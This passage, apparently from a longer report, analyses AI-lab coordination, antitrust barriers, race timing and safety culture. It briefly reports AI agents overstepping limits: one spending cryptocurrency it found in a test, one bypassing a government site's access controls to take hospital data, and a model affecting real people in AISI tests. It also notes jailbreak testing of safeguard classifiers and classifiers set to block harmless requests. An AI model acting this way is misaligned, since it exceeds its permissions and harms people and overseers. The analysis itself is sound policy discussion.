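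Amodei asked the government in September to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning. They could both be right, since a company can test its own models more carefully without anyone's permission but takes a legal risk if it agrees with rivals on how fast to train models.

Six days after Amodei's essay, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", and they treat the leaders' public replies on September 12 as part of an illegal deal. They do not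 object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The companies could argue that four people endorsing an essay is not an agreement. If so, their legal defense is stronger, but none of them has promised the others anything, which is bad for safety. The lawsuit could also discourage them from going further, because a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and even one that expects to win may not want to spend years in court.

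An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies one. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Anthropic has also asked for such guidance, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors and could use it to provide that guidance.

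Antitrust guidance could make it easier for companies to share test results and incident reports. It would give less protection to a joint pause, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Congress could pass such a law without any other country's consent, although he considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

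A law would also partly answer critics who suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Either company could slow down on its own, but it would then risk losing ground to the other.

### How much time would an agreement buy?

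An agreement among the leading developers does not bind the ones that trail them. Amodei accepts this limit and writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

Suppose the leaders are 12 months away from a dangerous level of capability at their normal speed, and the followers are six months behind. The followers then have 18 months of progress to make, measured at the leaders' normal speed. Only the leaders agree to slow down.

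| Followers' speed, compared with the leaders' normal speed | When followers reach the dangerous level | Most time an agreement can gain | Leaders' speed if they arrive at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 months | 12 months | 50% |
| 100% | 18 months | 6 months | 67% |
| 125% | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 83% |

If the followers move at the leaders' normal speed, the agreement can gain at most six months, the length of the lead. The leaders could gain all of that time by working at two-thirds of their normal speed. Stopping completely would gain nothing more, because the followers would overtake them after six months and still reach the dangerous level in month 18.

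The first row shows what might happen if the followers depended on copying the leaders and so slowed down too. The last row might apply if the followers were buying large numbers of American chips. Restricting chip exports and protecting model weights from theft would therefore help sustain an agreement. These measures would have to continue as long as the companies held back.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. In this example, a one-year delay is possible only if the followers slow to three-quarters speed, and a two-year delay only if they slow to half speed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants a slower pace but is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In the example, that advantage is enough for a delay of a few months, but a longer one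 would probably require China's cooperation.

Six months could still be valuable if the leaders spent it fixing known flaws in their tests or securing computer networks before weaker developers caught up. It would be worth much less if they spent it preparing to resume the race.

### Which vulnerabilities would this address?

An agreement among the leading companies is best suited to a Type-2a race between them. If each company would take more care provided its rivals did too, inspectors and a suitable law could be enough for as long as those companies stayed ahead. The agreement might not hold in a race between governments, because a government that wanted to win could order its companies to break it or build the system itself.

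The companies could also reduce the Type-2b danger from many small deployments by limiting the authority that customers can give their AI agents. Those limits would not affect anyone using an open-weight model. Once hundreds of groups could deploy a devastating system, a promise by four companies would not stop careless groups outside the agreement. The four could delay the spread of that ability by keeping their weights secret.

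A Type-0 mistake could still happen if every company kept the agreement, because they might all rely on the same faulty tests. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the standard that Anthropic wants rivals to match "woefully inadequate". If that is right, persuading every company to adopt it would remove the pressure to cut corners but would not make the systems safe. The companies would need to use the extra time to improve the standard and to let outsiders who disagreed with them test it.

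## Can developers be made more cautious?

An agreement among developers is easier to keep if the people running the companies want to be careful anyway. Bostrom calls attempts to change what people want "preference modification", and expects such attempts to provide only partial protection. AI developers may be easier to influence than most people, since only a few are at the frontier and they don't want a catastrophe.

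### How much can a change of motives achieve?

Bostrom is most hopeful about changing people's motives in Type-2a, where only a few powerful actors would have to change. He expects this to help little in Type-1, where halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent. He also expects little in Type-2b, where anyone trying to make billions of people less greedy has to compete with advertisers, religions, schools and social movements.

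Bostrom makes an exception for the early years of a Type-1 technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening job applicants more closely could then noticeably reduce the risk and give others time to prepare more lasting protection. Frontier AI is at a similar stage.

Suppose each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance of recklessly deploying a system that causes a catastrophe, and better habits halve that chance.

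| Developers | Total risk at 1% each | Total risk at 0.5% each | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 44% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% | 8% |

Greater caution halves the total risk when there are five developers, but barely reduces it when there are 500. Each of the 500 would have to cut its risk to one in 10,000 to bring the total down to 4.9 per cent. Efforts to make developers more careful are therefore most useful before dangerous capabilities spread.

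If all developers depend on the same safety method, halving the chance that it contains a fatal flaw halves the total risk, whether five developers use it or 500. A careful company that publishes a better test can therefore make its competitors safer too.

Reckless developers should also be easier to change than people who want destruction, because evidence of danger gives them a reason to stop. Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group and wants researchers to ask what experiences lead people to join it. It is also useful to ask what makes developers reckless, because the causes may include tight deadlines, investor pressure, and managers who dislike bad news, all of which a company can change.

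In a race, a modest change in one company's attitude can have a large effect on another's decision. In the earlier example, a leader that cares only about safety does better to wait only if the chance that its rival will also wait is above 71 per cent. If the rival's visible caution raised the leader's estimate of that chance from 60 to 75 per cent, the leader would switch from launching to waiting. If the rival did wait, the risk would fall from 10 to 2 per cent. Reducing enmity between companies would help in a similar way, because each would have less to fear from losing.

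Bostrom also says that making many people slightly more benevolent might help indirectly, by leading society to cooperate more and support stronger governance, even if the change was too small to prevent a catastrophe by itself. A cautious executive could likewise do more good by supporting a law that binds every company than by slowing down a single company.

### Hiring, training and safety culture

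Screening employees works best against malice. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the United States tightened its checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens. Bostrom points out that a would-be attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the checks concentrate on access to physical samples when information is increasingly the greater danger. In AI development, a background check might identify a spy but would not reveal that an honest engineer trusted a test too much.

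Training can address that kind of mistake. After several airline disasters in the 1970s, airlines began teaching junior crew members to question their captains, and captains to listen. When a United Airlines jet lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa in 1989, 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing, and the captain, Al Haynes, gave much of the credit to this training. One flight is weak evidence, and its crew could see that something was wrong, whereas AI developers would need to learn to question results that look good.

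Safety culture means the habits that determine what people in an organization do about a possible danger, especially when checking it would cause a delay. NASA's history shows how much culture matters and how hard it is to change. The agency promised reforms after *Challenger*, but in 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch. The official investigation concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. If seven deaths and a public inquiry did not permanently change NASA's culture, a few embarrassing AI incidents may not change that of AI developers.

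One sign of a good safety culture in an AI company is a willingness to publish unflattering findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview admits that the company discovered mistakes late in its evaluation. These mistakes had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and trusting the model's written reasoning too much. Anthropic added that it was not confident it had found every such problem. Such disclosures let outsiders check a company's claims, but they do not show that the company will delay a product when it finds a problem.

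### Protecting people who speak up

Employees often know about a danger before anyone else. Bostrom suggests better whistleblower systems as one of several partial measures for biotechnology. Such systems could help with AI too, but only if employees can report a problem without ruining themselves.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to promise this although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report. In 2025 California passed a law that forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger and requires the developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law's main protections cover staff whose job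 is to assess or manage such risks, so an ordinary engineer who noticed a problem might have less protection.

American aviation encourages pilots to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, they have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Flying has become much safer since then, although better aircraft and training also contributed. A similar system for AI could collect reports of small failures that companies now have little reason to share, but it would not help with flaws that no employee had noticed.

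### Liability, boards and public warnings

Making companies pay for accidents gives even a selfish executive a reason to be careful. Shipping offers some encouraging evidence. Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, a spill-response organization funded by tanker owners. Liability may have contributed, but so did rules on ship design, and much of the decline came before the United States greatly increased tanker owners' liability in 1990.

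Liability is a much weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. At $1 million per death, damages for 1.2 billion deaths would be $1.2 quadrillion, about ten times the world's annual output. No company could pay this, and there might be no court left to order payment. Liability would work better for smaller accidents, and could push companies to fix faults that might later cause a large one.

Legal authority may not be enough for a board of directors to stop a reckless chief executive. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within a week. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute was not about a particular dangerous system, and a board with a clear safety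 objection might win more support. But employees may not support the objection if delaying a product would lower the value of their shares.

Public warnings have sometimes persuaded scientists to wait. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Researchers largely complied until the following year, when scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California. The 2023 letter asking AI companies to pause had far more signatures but did not persuade them to do so. Berg's colleagues depended mostly on public grants and had little immediate profit to lose, whereas AI companies had investors, customers and rivals.

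A warning can also draw attention to dangerous knowledge. Bostrom describes a dispute over whether to publish certain bird flu research, in which public argument probably made the results better known. This danger is smaller for misaligned AI, because learning that a safety test is unreliable does not tell anyone how to build a powerful model. But a warning that describes a model's extraordinary abilities might encourage competitors to hurry.

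### Anthropic holds back a model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organizations that maintain important software so that they could repair their systems first. The software developer Simon Willison agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), noting that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that no model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 had at first been kept from the public entirely.

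Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction, so the decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up sales for safety when no rule forces it to. For the same reason, Anthropic could end the restriction whenever it liked. The essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company did not always follow the policy either, because it missed the deadline for discussing the model's risks.

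Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model it had made safe for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that would reliably defeat these safeguards, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic said it had set the classifiers to block some harmless requests so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

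Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, attributed the timing of the release to greater confidence in the safeguards. But Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. A company preparing to go public has a strong reason to show investors a new product. Better safeguards and the desire for revenue could both have influenced the decision, and the dates do not show which mattered more.

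Anthropic kept its lead despite the restriction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, Fable 5 outscored the competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. This suggests that a leading developer can stay ahead despite a short delay, at least if it keeps using the model itself in the meantime.

Keeping a model from the public protects people from malicious customers, but a misaligned model could still do harm from inside the company. Anthropic was worried enough about an early version of Mythos Preview to spend 24 hours checking its alignment before employees could use it widely, the first time the company had done this. Employees began using the model on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement, and Anthropic later said they used it heavily, including for coding and generating data.

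The safeguards on Fable 5 likewise deal mainly with what users ask for. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by nearly every measure, but warned that its methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems. In some of the UK AI Security Institute's later tests, Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, took actions that affected real people and organizations. So the Mythos case is good evidence that a company can be cautious about misuse, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a profitable model over doubts about alignment.

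Anthropic's caution had delayed the release, but the US government interrupted it more abruptly. On June 12, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

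### Microsoft writes a code for its models

Another approach is to make the AI systems themselves more cautious. On September 14, 2026, two days after the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself. The company intends the code to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

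An agent that followed Microsoft's draft code of conduct would not have spent the cryptocurrency it found during a test, or bypassed a government website's access controls to download hospital data. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and was still asking for public comments when Woollacott (2026) reported on it in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Even after being trained on the code, a model might follow it in familiar situations but not in others, as Anthropic has found with its efforts to shape Claude's character.

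The code could also put Microsoft at a disadvantage. If its agent completes 90 of every 100 tasks and abandons the rest, while a rival's agent completes 95 by breaking a rule in five of them, customers who notice only the finished work will prefer the rival. Liability could make a cautious model easier to sell, because customers who have to pay for damage from broken rules may prefer Microsoft.

### When caution backfires

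A cautious company may lose to a bolder one. Suppose only the first powerful system matters, and the careful developer has a 60 per cent chance of building it. Its system would carry a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, and its rival's would carry a 10 per cent risk. The total risk is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10, or 6.4 per cent.

The careful developer now halves its own risk to 2 per cent, but the extra work slows it down. If its chance of being first falls to 50 per cent, the total risk drops to 6 per cent. If its chance falls to 40 per cent, the total risk rises to 6.8 per cent, and the extra caution has made the world less safe. The developer can lose up to 15 percentage points of its chance of being first before the extra caution raises the total risk. The figures are invented, but they show why a company should choose precautions that remove a lot of risk for each week of delay.

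Bostrom similarly writes that one actor's decision to be more careful may not help much with a Type-2a vulnerability. He is unsure that people should be more cautious in general, but would encourage caution where a mistake could cause a global disaster. When people take risks because they get the profit or prestige while others bear the danger, he expects appeals to conscience to have little effect and thinks stronger global governance may be necessary.

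Incentives may also matter more than character, as the experiment on an idealized AI race suggested. A careful executive who replaces a bold one still faces the same investors and rivals. Anthropic made a similar point in its system card for Mythos Preview, calling it "alarming" that the world was heading rapidly toward superhuman systems without stronger ways of ensuring safety across the industry.

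Cautious people may also leave the companies that most need them. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Such moves can increase the total risk even if they make the new employer safer. Suppose two companies each pose a 1 per cent risk, and several safety researchers move from one to the other. The first company's risk might rise to 1.5 per cent, while the second's might fall only to 0.8 per cent because it already had many people doing similar work. The combined risk would then rise from about 2 to about 2.3 per cent.

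Staying at an AI developer would help only if managers listened to the researcher's warnings. A researcher they ignore may do more good by leaving and explaining why, which is another reason to protect former employees who speak publicly.
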